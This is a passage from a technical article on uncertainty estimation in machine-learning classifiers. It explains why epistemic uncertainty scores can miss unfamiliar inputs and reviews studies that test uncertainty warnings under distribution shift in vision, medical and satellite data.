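| More data lowers both numbers | A high aleatoric number does not show that more data would be useless |
| Label noise raises both numbers by similar percentages | Epistemic flags will also pick out inputs that are merely ambiguous |
| The epistemic number hardly moves in step 2 | The models may be too alike, or more data of this kind may have little left to teach them |
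| The labels differ much less often than the aleatoric number predicts | The aleatoric number includes some of the model's own ignorance |

The rank correlation from step 1 only helps interpret these results. If it is above 0.9 and both ratios are high, the two numbers are effectively the same score, and the developer should report only the total. If it is high but both ratios are low, ambiguous inputs may just be rare in the training data. Step 4 gives a rough answer, since a disagreement rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points when a group has 100 inputs. The result of step 5 can outweigh the others, because a cleanly separated epistemic number is no use as a warning if softmax confidence catches more of the cases that matter.

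## Why epistemic uncertainty can stay low on an unfamiliar input

Mutual information is high only when the plausible models disagree, and a distance score is high only when an input's features lie far from those of the training examples. Either score can stay low on an unfamiliar input. The input may share the features that the network uses to recognise a known class, it may lie so far from the training data that every model becomes certain of the same answer, or the models may be so large that they hardly differ.

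### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on only three classes from CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of test images from those classes. They then showed it dogs, which it had not been trained to tell from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

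An ensemble may not flag an unfamiliar input if its networks all rely on the same cue. Suppose five networks each learn that fur means cat, because fur is enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks. All five give a dog a 99% probability of being a cat, so the mutual information is zero. It would rise only if some networks had learned another cue, such as the shape of the face, on which dogs and cats differ.

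Li and colleagues also asked how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the distance formula. They trained a linear detector on the features of ImageNet images and OOD images. This detector isn't an option in practice because it needs examples of the inputs it has to catch, but it indicates how well the features distinguish the two groups. Even this detector made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any feature-based score, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

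The distance formula added errors of its own by giving weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made the same network worse at detecting textures and unfamiliar plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive therefore can't choose the right combinations in advance.

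Medical imaging has a similar problem, where it is harder to notice. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find prostate tumours in either ordinary stained slides or infrared images of the same tissue. The infrared images record the tissue's chemistry in ten channels. The infrared networks were right on 76.4% of test images and the stained-slide networks on 83.9%. Networks trained on artificial stained slides computed from the infrared images reached 83.2%, so the infrared images did contain the necessary information.

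The infrared networks largely ignored the structure of the tissue. Removing all spatial detail and retraining lowered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points for stained slides. The chemical signal alone fitted most of the training examples, so training did little to make the network learn shapes. Oh and colleagues tested eleven epistemic scores by rejecting the most uncertain images and measuring calibration on the rest. All eleven did worse on the infrared networks. The researchers attribute this to difficult cases often differing from easy ones in the structure of glands and surrounding tissue, which these networks barely register. They did not test this explanation separately, and their test images came from new patients but not new kinds of tissue.

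### Certainty far from the training data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative value with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the whole network is a linear function of its input. There are only finitely many patterns of active units, so if someone multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, the pattern eventually stops changing. From then on, the logit of class $k$ follows a straight line:

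$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

Here $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that pattern. As $\alpha$ grows, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the other logits grows without limit. With two classes and a logit difference of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost every direction, provided that no two classes' logits have identical slopes. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by two, for example, only means that the input has to move about twice as far to reach the same confidence.

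The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Scaling pushed pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers moved them back into it, all four ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images. Measurements in a table may have no fixed range. For example, a laboratory value recorded in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large.

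*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It proves that as one feature of an input moves further and further out, softmax confidence, total entropy, the variance between models and mutual information all settle at fixed values. The value for mutual information follows from Hein and colleagues' result. Far enough out, each member of the ensemble assigns all its probability to one class, so the aleatoric part vanishes and the epistemic part equals the entropy of the members' votes. With five members and two classes, a 3–2 vote gives 0.97 bits, a 4–1 vote gives 0.72, and a unanimous vote gives 0, which provides no warning however far away the input is.

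Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably identify OOD inputs. Their proof supports a weaker claim, that the scores do not keep rising with distance from the training data. A score that levels off at a high value would still flag the input. They acknowledge that the level depends on how much the ensemble members disagree. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, an ordinary ensemble had large areas of constant uncertainty, while one trained to encourage differences among its members showed much less of this. However, the first ensemble was scored by the variance between models and the second by mutual information, so the greater diversity may not explain the whole improvement. Ulmer and Cinà also leave open whether the proof extends to smoother alternatives to ReLU, such as the GELU used in many language models.

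### Large models that agree

Ensembles of larger networks can disagree less, even though a larger network has more ways to fit the same data. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, varying the width of the networks and the number of training images. On the digits, mutual information, which measures disagreement within the ensemble, fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where they had expected it to peak. Monte Carlo dropout showed much the same pattern.

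In the region of the dip, the CIFAR-10 networks gave photographs of house numbers lower epistemic uncertainty than familiar photographs, so the AUROC fell below 0.5. Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why the same reversal occurred in small networks with a lot of training data. Large networks with a lot of data detected the house numbers well, so these results do not support a rule that larger networks give worse warnings.

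Very small training sets can also produce low epistemic uncertainty in other set-ups. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) studies image classifiers in an artificial setting where the true class probabilities are known, so the model's error can be measured directly. It attributes the artificially low epistemic values on small datasets to overfitting, which makes the models overconfident.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation for the effect of size. Suppose that, on an unfamiliar input, each network in a large collection predicts either 99/1 or 1/99 with equal chance, which gives 0.92 bits of mutual information, as in the disagreement case earlier. If we divide the networks into groups of 100 and treat each group's average as one model, the averages all lie close to 50/50, and the mutual information drops to about 0.007 bits. Total uncertainty is still 1 bit,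 so nearly all of it now counts as aleatoric, although the input has not changed.

Kirsch observed this by grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information on images of house numbers shrank, and its AUROC for detecting them slowly declined. Regrouping cannot affect total uncertainty because the average prediction over all 24 networks stays the same.

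The hypothesis is that a wide network resembles one of these groups because it averages over many internal units whose individual predictions would differ. To test it, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Making the networks 128 times wider reduced the average gap in mutual information between clothing and digits from 0.188 to 0.100, but the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.848. Because the amounts shrank while the ranking improved slightly, a developer who switches to larger networks needs a new threshold but not necessarily a new score. Total uncertainty did slightly better than mutual information at every width.

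Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights. Their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. Kirsch says this fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The extracted ensemble's total uncertainty was also worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original wide network. Kirsch's tentative link to theory is weaker. It relies on the idea that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function regardless of their starting weights, but the variance formula that Zanger and colleagues use for such networks gives values well above zero away from the training data.

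Less disagreement can also mean that the models have less left to learn. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides a model's epistemic loss into a part visible as disagreement within an ensemble and a part the ensemble misses. Disagreement shrank as the language models grew, but the estimated visible share of the loss rose overall in all five model families. For example, if the total loss fell from 1 to 0.2 while the visible part fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the visible share would rise from 30% to 50%. Among the larger public models, disagreement also predicted epistemic uncertainty better than entropy did. Shrinking disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that an ensemble has become worse at warning of epistemic uncertainty.

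### Doubt about the label and unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the mismatch described earlier between doubt about the label and unfamiliarity with the input, which a better estimate of that doubt cannot fix. A warning that treats doubt as a measure of unfamiliarity will miss unfamiliar inputs when doubt is low and flag familiar ones when it is high.

Familiar inputs can have high label uncertainty. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the uncertainty scores was only around 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes classifiers whose training data contained wrong labels. Low-confidence errors made up 93.2% of their errors on familiar images, and the scores for these errors also overlapped with those for OOD images. Flagging such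 familiar images is a false alarm only if the flag is meant to identify unfamiliar inputs.

A low uncertainty score on an OOD input is the more dangerous mistake. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, using ImageNet-OOD, textures, and plants and animals as OOD images. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images would pass. On average, 66.5% of the OOD images also passed when scored by softmax confidence, and more than 60% passed with three other scores computed from the logits, including entropy. Pictures of striped surfaces were especially hard to detect, and all the logit scores performed close to chance on them.

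The rate was even higher for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. With the same kind of threshold, 95% or more of the pairs from a dataset of image captions passed, as they would have with a random score. However, the captions use the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of them correctly. If the goal is to warn about errors, those pairs should pass.

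All these pass rates come from single networks, and none of the scores is mutual information. They show that label uncertainty often misses OOD inputs, but not how many an ensemble would miss. Epistemic scores do better in direct tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three epistemic measures using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably. A measure that counts only changes in the predicted class did worse, because it is zero whenever all the models predict the same class. Hofman and colleagues also found that ensembles beat a single network on far-OOD images. Mutual information can therefore help flag unfamiliar inputs on some shifts, even though it does not measure unfamiliarity itself. Li and colleagues' conceptual objection still stands, but these results weaken the case for abandoning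 the score.

### Would unlimited data silence the warning?

Li and colleagues also argue against epistemic uncertainty in particular. With unlimited familiar data, they say, the model becomes certain of its weights and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero on every input. OOD inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be what distinguishes them from familiar ones.

One experiment demonstrated this with a linear layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet. A Laplace approximation estimated the uncertainty in the layer's weights. As the training set grew, this uncertainty shrank, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection deteriorated towards that of a single network with the best-fitting weights.

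A linear layer has few weights, and even slight variation in the training data can determine them. In the Laplace formula from earlier, suppose the prior strength is 1, the predicted probabilities are 0.5, and the second feature is always +0.1 or −0.1 in training, independently of the first. A new input with 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second then has a logit variance of 0.8 after 100 training examples, 0.04 after 10,000 and 0.0004 after a million. The variance becomes this small even though the second feature is ten times further from zero than in any training example, because the formula treats the logit as linear beyond the training data too.

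A more flexible model need not make that assumption. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, defined by how similar the function's values at any two inputs should be. Suppose the similarity is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs, and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. For an input at 3, which is 2 away from the nearest possible example, the variance before any training is 1. No number of examples can bring it below

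$$1 - e^{-2 \times 2} \approx 0.98$$

With this similarity, knowing the function exactly from 0 to 1 narrows down its value at 3 no more than knowing its value at 1 does. If the function supplies a classifier's logit, the plausible logits at 3 stay almost as spread out as they were before training, even after a million examples between 0 and 1. The same happens in Young's example of two clinics, which doesn't involve distance.

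The popular alternative similarity, $e^{-d^2/2}$, allows only extremely smooth functions, which unlimited data between 0 and 1 would in principle determine everywhere. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore correct for models whose assumptions let familiar data determine the function elsewhere, but not for epistemic uncertainty in general.

Evidence from neural networks also suggests that epistemic uncertainty does not collapse completely at realistic scales. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that the usual halving of epistemic uncertainty when the data double is not guaranteed for networks with far more weights than the data can determine. In their vision and language experiments, uncertainty on both familiar and OOD inputs followed predictable curves as the models and datasets grew, and even large datasets typically left meaningful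 epistemic uncertainty.

Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. For example, if there are two classes, the response falls off with distance $d$ as $e^{-d^2}$, and the total weight difference between the classes is 10, then both probabilities lie between 45% and 55% once the nearest training example is more than 2.2 away. This result concerns softmax confidence rather than disagreement between models, but it shows that certainty far from the data depends on the classifier's architecture.

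All these models still need a useful measure of distance. Distances between raw pixels poorly reflect what a photograph shows, so developers usually measure distance between learned features. If those features place a dog near the cats in the training data, a Gaussian process will report low uncertainty. A flexible model therefore avoids the collapse in Li and colleagues' demonstration, but it can still report low uncertainty when the network never learned the features that distinguish a new input from its training data.

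### Remedies during training

The most direct remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs in training. In outlier exposure, the network learns to classify the familiar examples and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for a second set of examples, the outliers:

$$L = \text{average of } \ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \ell(f(x'), u)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual logarithmic loss, $x$ is a familiar input with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, using other small photographs as outliers. This improved detection on most of their new-class tests, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift. The network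 had learned to give uncertain predictions for unusual photographs that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

Hein and colleagues used random noise as outliers, together with altered versions of the noise on which the network was most confident. The error rate on familiar CIFAR-10 images was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training, so accuracy didn't suffer. The gain in OOD detection varied with the type of OOD input. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence for the CIFAR-10 networks.

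| OOD images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 (other small photographs) | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet classes unlike CIFAR-10's | 0.858 | 0.859 |

Training on noise did not teach the network anything useful about other natural photographs, which are the harder and often the more realistic case. The network's confidence also still grew far from the data. The median factor needed to make it 99.9% confident rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but it could still reach high confidence.

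Another remedy is to add an "other" class, which gives the classifier the "none of these" option that softmax lacks. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to "other", but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An "other" class can work when developers know roughly what will turn up, such as empty frames from a wildlife camera, but it is much less dependable on a road, where each unexpected object may be different.

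Another approach is to model the training inputs themselves, without the classifier, and flag any input with a low probability density. But a better density model is not always a better detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs falls with distance from 0, and using it to rank inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left, gives larger values a lower density and has an AUROC of 0.92. It does better only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right, which a developer would not know. In a test with real images, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting textures, many of which it could reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

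Pretraining on larger and more varied data is the most direct way to address the missing features, because a network trained to distinguish many things is more likely to have learned what separates a dog from a cat. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that OOD detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet, but progress on difficult cases was slow. Using features from the largest network in their scaling tests, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear detector still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical score did worse than that detector on every network.

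Some of the gains from pretraining also arise because the networks had already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Several of the best networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, before their final training on ImageNet's thousand classes. Their detection scores jumped, although their accuracy hardly changed. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the networks detect classes that are new to them. A developer who starts from pretrained weights should check, as far as the records allow, that the pretraining data did not include the test inputs.

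Someone may also alter an input to lower the model's uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) shows that deliberate changes to an input can manipulate both the predictions and the uncertainty of Bayesian models. When people have a reason to deceive the classifier, low epistemic uncertainty is not evidence that an input is genuine.

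## Testing the warning under distribution shift

Epistemic uncertainty can stay low on an unfamiliar input, so good results on familiar test data do not show how well a warning will work in use. A developer has to test the warning on the kinds of changed data that the classifier will receive.

### Designing the test

1. List the changes that deployment will bring, such as a new scanner, bad weather or patients from another region, and collect labelled inputs for each. Where a change comes in degrees, apply it artificially at several strengths to test inputs that already have labels.
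2. Choose the score and its threshold on held-out familiar data, for example so that the warning flags 10% of familiar inputs. Keep both fixed from then on.
3. At each severity, count the errors the warning catches, the errors it misses and the coverage.
4. Repeat this with softmax confidence and with total uncertainty, each set to flag the same share of familiar inputs.
5. Report inputs from new classes separately. Every answer to them is wrong, so the share of errors caught is simply the share of inputs flagged.

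The table shows invented results for 1,000 inputs at each level.

| Inputs | Errors | Flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 100 | 48 | 32 | 90% | 3.6% |
| Moderate shift | 250 | 260 | 150 | 100 | 74% | 13.5% |
| Severe shift | 600 | 400 | 300 | 300 | 60% | 50% |

The warning catches 60% of the errors both on familiar inputs and under the moderate shift. But the classifier makes more errors under the shift, so the error rate among unflagged answers almost quadruples. Under the severe shift, the warning flags 40% of the inputs and catches half of the errors, only slightly better than the 40% it would catch by flagging as many inputs at random.

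Many studies report only an AUROC for the shifted data, which does not test the threshold. If a shift doubled every uncertainty score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold chosen beforehand might flag nearly everything. Other studies reject a fixed share of the shifted inputs, such as the most uncertain 10%, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for every shift. Both methods test how well the score ranks inputs, but a warning in use also needs its original threshold to work on shifted data.

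Artificial corruptions make it easy to vary the severity of a shift, but real shifts are a better guide to deployment. Real shifts are also harder to interpret, because when a classifier moves to another hospital, the patients, the machines and the way doctors assign labels may all differ at once. Labelled data from the new site are usually scarce too, which makes estimates imprecise. If a sample contains only 50 errors and the warning flags 30 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

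### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each. They measured softmax confidence and the entropy of the prediction. For ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, this entropy is the total uncertainty, which they did not split.

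They summarized calibration mainly with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, if half of the predictions have 90% confidence but 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 0.05.

Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under slight corruption but a significantly higher one as the corruption increased. The method keeps the same constant when the images change. It still improved on an uncorrected network, but ensembles and dropout tended to do better.

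Ensembles of ten networks had the best accuracy and calibration under stronger corruption, and five networks gave most of the gain. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help in the same way, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues also ran a test close to the one described above, measuring how many predictions exceeded a given confidence and how accurate those predictions were. Ensembles and dropout were more accurate at high confidence.

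A method's results on clean data did not always predict its results under shift. Variational inference, which learns a distribution for every weight in the network, had the lowest accuracy on clean handwritten digits. But when the digits were rotated or moved far enough, it gave much better probabilities than any other method. Most methods also gave confident answers to images from a dataset that contained no digits.

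### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features. They trained only a linear classification layer on top of each encoder, which is a common way to use such models. The warning score was plain softmax confidence. For calibration they used 400 clean images per dataset, since a developer may have no corrupted ones before deployment.

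The test added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five severities. The table gives the mean accuracy over the 16 encoders and four classification datasets.

| Corruption | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

At severity 5 the cloud covers the whole image, so even a perfect classifier might be unable to identify the ground below. Confidence should then be very low, but it fell much less than accuracy did, and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder. Calibration on clean images did not help to choose between encoders, since the rank correlation between their ECE on clean images and at cloud severity 3 was only 0.07.

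Temperature scaling made almost no difference under cloud. At severity 3, the average ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles lowered the ECE somewhat at severity 3, but it remained large. For one encoder, the ensemble raised the ECE by 0.027 at severity 5.

This was a weak test of ensembles, however, because each consisted of five linear layers on top of the same encoder. If cloud makes the encoder's features misleading, all five layers receive them. The subensemble in the *probly* benchmark had a similar structure, and its epistemic score was no better than chance at detecting OOD images. Lehmann and colleagues also evaluated the ensemble's average prediction but did not test whether disagreement among its members would have given a better warning.

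Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. But it raised the ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108, so calibration would be worse in ordinary weather.

To test abstention, Lehmann and colleagues rejected the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the corruption increased, and they concluded that abstention cannot avoid confident errors. Part of the decline is arithmetic and would occur even if all the rejected answers were wrong. Rejecting them would raise accuracy to 93% if it started at 84%, but only to 17% if it started at 15%.

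A better measure is the excess area under the risk–coverage curve. This is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, minus the average that a perfect ranking would give, so 0 is the best possible value. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. If every encoder had the mean accuracy, a random ranking would score about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 in these three cases. Confidence became much worse at ranking errors, but it probably still did better than chance even under the heaviest cloud. The 10% test used a new threshold at each severity, so the study does not show how many cloudy images a threshold fixed on clean data would have flagged.

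Confident errors were still a serious problem. In about 10% of cases, the encoder's features had changed more than usual and the classifier was wrong with over 90% confidence. The share was 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise reports that classifiers fell further short of perfect abstention as shifts became more severe.

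### New scanners and new hospitals

In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied real differences between sources of fetal ultrasound images. They trained 160 classifiers, five for each combination of eight uncertainty methods and four tasks. The main task was to identify which part of the fetus an image shows. The others were to identify the scanner, the image type and the mother's weight group.

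None of the eight methods split uncertainty. Four used the entropy of the prediction, and two trained an extra output to estimate the loss or the chance of an error. The other two measured the density of the features, which is the closest of these to an epistemic score. The ensemble was again a lightweight version, with several output layers on one network.

Accuracy at identifying body parts fell on images from another site, and fell further on images from African clinics with less advanced scanners. For nearly every uncertainty method, the networks trained to identify scanners were best at recognising these images as out-of-distribution. But when Wong and colleagues used each network's uncertainty to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain, the scanner networks generally did worse than networks trained to identify body parts.

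The best OOD detectors were worse at avoiding errors because of the task their networks had trained on, not because of which of the eight methods they used. A network that identifies scanners has to use texture and noise, which reveal an unfamiliar scanner even when the body part is still easy to recognise. It therefore flags many inputs that are classified correctly.

The result also depended on the type of shift. When the OOD images showed other parts of the body but came from the same source as the training data, the body-part networks were by far the best detectors. A single OOD test with images from another hospital would not have shown this.

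*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar mismatch when comparing uncertainty methods. The correlation between the methods' results on OOD detection and on selective prediction was only 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the OOD images and the loss. An OOD benchmark alone is therefore a poor way to choose a warning meant to catch errors.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested warnings about individual diagnoses. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the networks decided which of up to 12 findings, such as fluid in the lungs, were present. The main warning score was confidence, measured as the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold.

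Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, depending on the site and network. Confidence separated true from false reports with an AUROC of about 0.61 to 0.69. This separation was modest, but it did not fall sharply at the new hospitals. For one network, the AUROC was 0.646 at the training hospital and 0.685 in Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half of that network's reports in Hanoi lowered the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%.

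The decision thresholds transferred much less well. At the training hospital, the network found 42.4% of the cases of edema, which is excess fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it found only 0.8%. The AUROC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83, so the network ranked the X-rays reasonably well but almost never gave a score high enough to report the condition. This threshold was for the diagnosis, but a fixed uncertainty threshold for the warning could fail in the same way.

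Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that influenced an answer, could improve the warning. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this number to the confidence-based score, using weights chosen at the training hospital. The results ruled out an AUROC gain above 0.011 at any site.

For one network, the addition lowered the warning's AUROC in Hanoi by 0.023. At a given level of confidence, maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. A developer who combines several scores should therefore check on data from the new site whether any score's relationship to errors has reversed.

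The hospitals are harder to compare because their X-rays were labelled differently. The training hospital's labels came from written reports and contained many mistakes, while panels of radiologists labelled the outside X-rays. Some apparent errors at the training hospital were probably correct answers, which would make confidence look worse there than it was.

### Object detectors on paintings and tattoos

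An object detector has to locate each object in an image as well as classify it. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested three detectors on ordinary photographs and on six shifted collections, including bad weather, paintings, sketches and tattoos. They ran each detector several times with random parts switched off and used entropy to measure total uncertainty.

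The table gives their results with Monte Carlo dropout. Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors and runs from 0 to 1.

| Detector | mAP, photographs | mAP, tattoos | Entropy, photographs | Entropy, tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 0.796 | 1.569 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 0.00920 | 0.01121 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 0.0936 | 0.1247 |

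All three detectors lost more than two thirds of their accuracy. Entropy nearly doubled for Faster R-CNN but rose by only 22% for YOLOv8x and 33% for RT-DETRx. Müller and colleagues take these smaller increases as a sign that YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx are overconfident.

The raw entropy values are not comparable across detectors because the detectors express their predictions differently. Faster R-CNN splits a total probability of 1 among all classes. The other two give a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, and the study averages the entropies of these probabilities. With 80 classes, complete doubt about one class adds only 1/80 of a bit, or 0.0125 bits, to the average. Adding up the entropies instead gives about 0.74 and 0.90 bits for YOLOv8x. These values are closer to Faster R-CNN's scale, but the rise is still much smaller than Faster R-CNN's.

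The average entropy also did not always track the loss of accuracy. YOLOv8x's mAP was 0.382 on paintings and only 0.261 on handmade objects, but its average entropy was almost the same, at 0.01026 and 0.01024. A monitor based only on average entropy would have missed this drop.

In object detection, uncertainty scores for reported objects also cannot flag the objects a detector misses. Detectors discard boxes with low confidence before the entropy calculation, so an overlooked pedestrian may leave no box to flag. Such misses lower the mAP but are not included in the entropy. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the confidence threshold for keeping boxes. They also report only average entropy on the shifted images, which does not show how many wrong boxes a warning would catch.

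### Alzheimer's forecasts in an outside cohort

The best case for an epistemic warning in these studies comes from medical forecasting. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) predicted whether a patient would have normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia at the next visit. They used records from 2,039 participants in a North American research programme and tested the model, without retraining it, on 300 patients from a separate cohort.

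The study measured epistemic uncertainty directly, using an ensemble of five models, each trained on a different random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. The models also forecast a dementia score, an orientation test score and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The variance split described earlier gave the two kinds of uncertainty for these forecasts.

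Average accuracy across the three diagnoses fell from 88% to 75% in the outside cohort. Epistemic uncertainty rose by 34% for the dementia score, 21% for orientation and 47% for hippocampal volume. Aleatoric uncertainty changed by less than 10% in each case. This is the pattern to hope for when a model is applied to unfamiliar patients.

Epistemic uncertainty also helped to identify which predictions were wrong. The 30% of outside records with the highest values contained about 61% of the misclassified cases, roughly twice as many as a random choice would. If the classifier got 75 of 300 records wrong, a doctor who reviewed the 90 flagged records would see about 46 of the errors. The other 210 records would still contain about 29 errors, an error rate of 14% instead of 25%.

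Hariharan and colleagues did not compare this score with total uncertainty or with the confidence of the diagnosis, so the result does not show that splitting the uncertainty helped. They also ranked the records within the outside cohort instead of applying a threshold from the original cohort. Since epistemic uncertainty was generally higher in the outside cohort, a threshold that flagged 30% of the original records might flag a considerably larger share of the outside records.

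The mix of patients may explain part of the rise, because the outside cohort had more people with established dementia. In the original data, the epistemic uncertainty of the dementia score was about eight times as high for patients with dementia as for cognitively normal people, while the aleatoric uncertainty was about twice as high. A larger share of dementia patients would therefore raise the epistemic average more than the aleatoric one, even if the new patients were as familiar to the classifier as earlier patients with the same diagnosis.

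The outside records also lacked six of the cognitive measures that the model uses, so the researchers filled the gaps with averages from the training data. They think this lowered epistemic uncertainty, because everyone in the outside cohort received the same values. The substitution probably also caused some of the errors, so the test reflects missing measurements as well as new patients.

### Comparing the scores on the same predictions

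A fair test of the split has to compare epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty on the same classifier. Detavernier and De Bock (2026) made this comparison on 14 small tabular datasets in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*. For the shifted test, they used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. They trained it on only 50 examples and replaced about 20% of the feature values in those examples with random alternatives.

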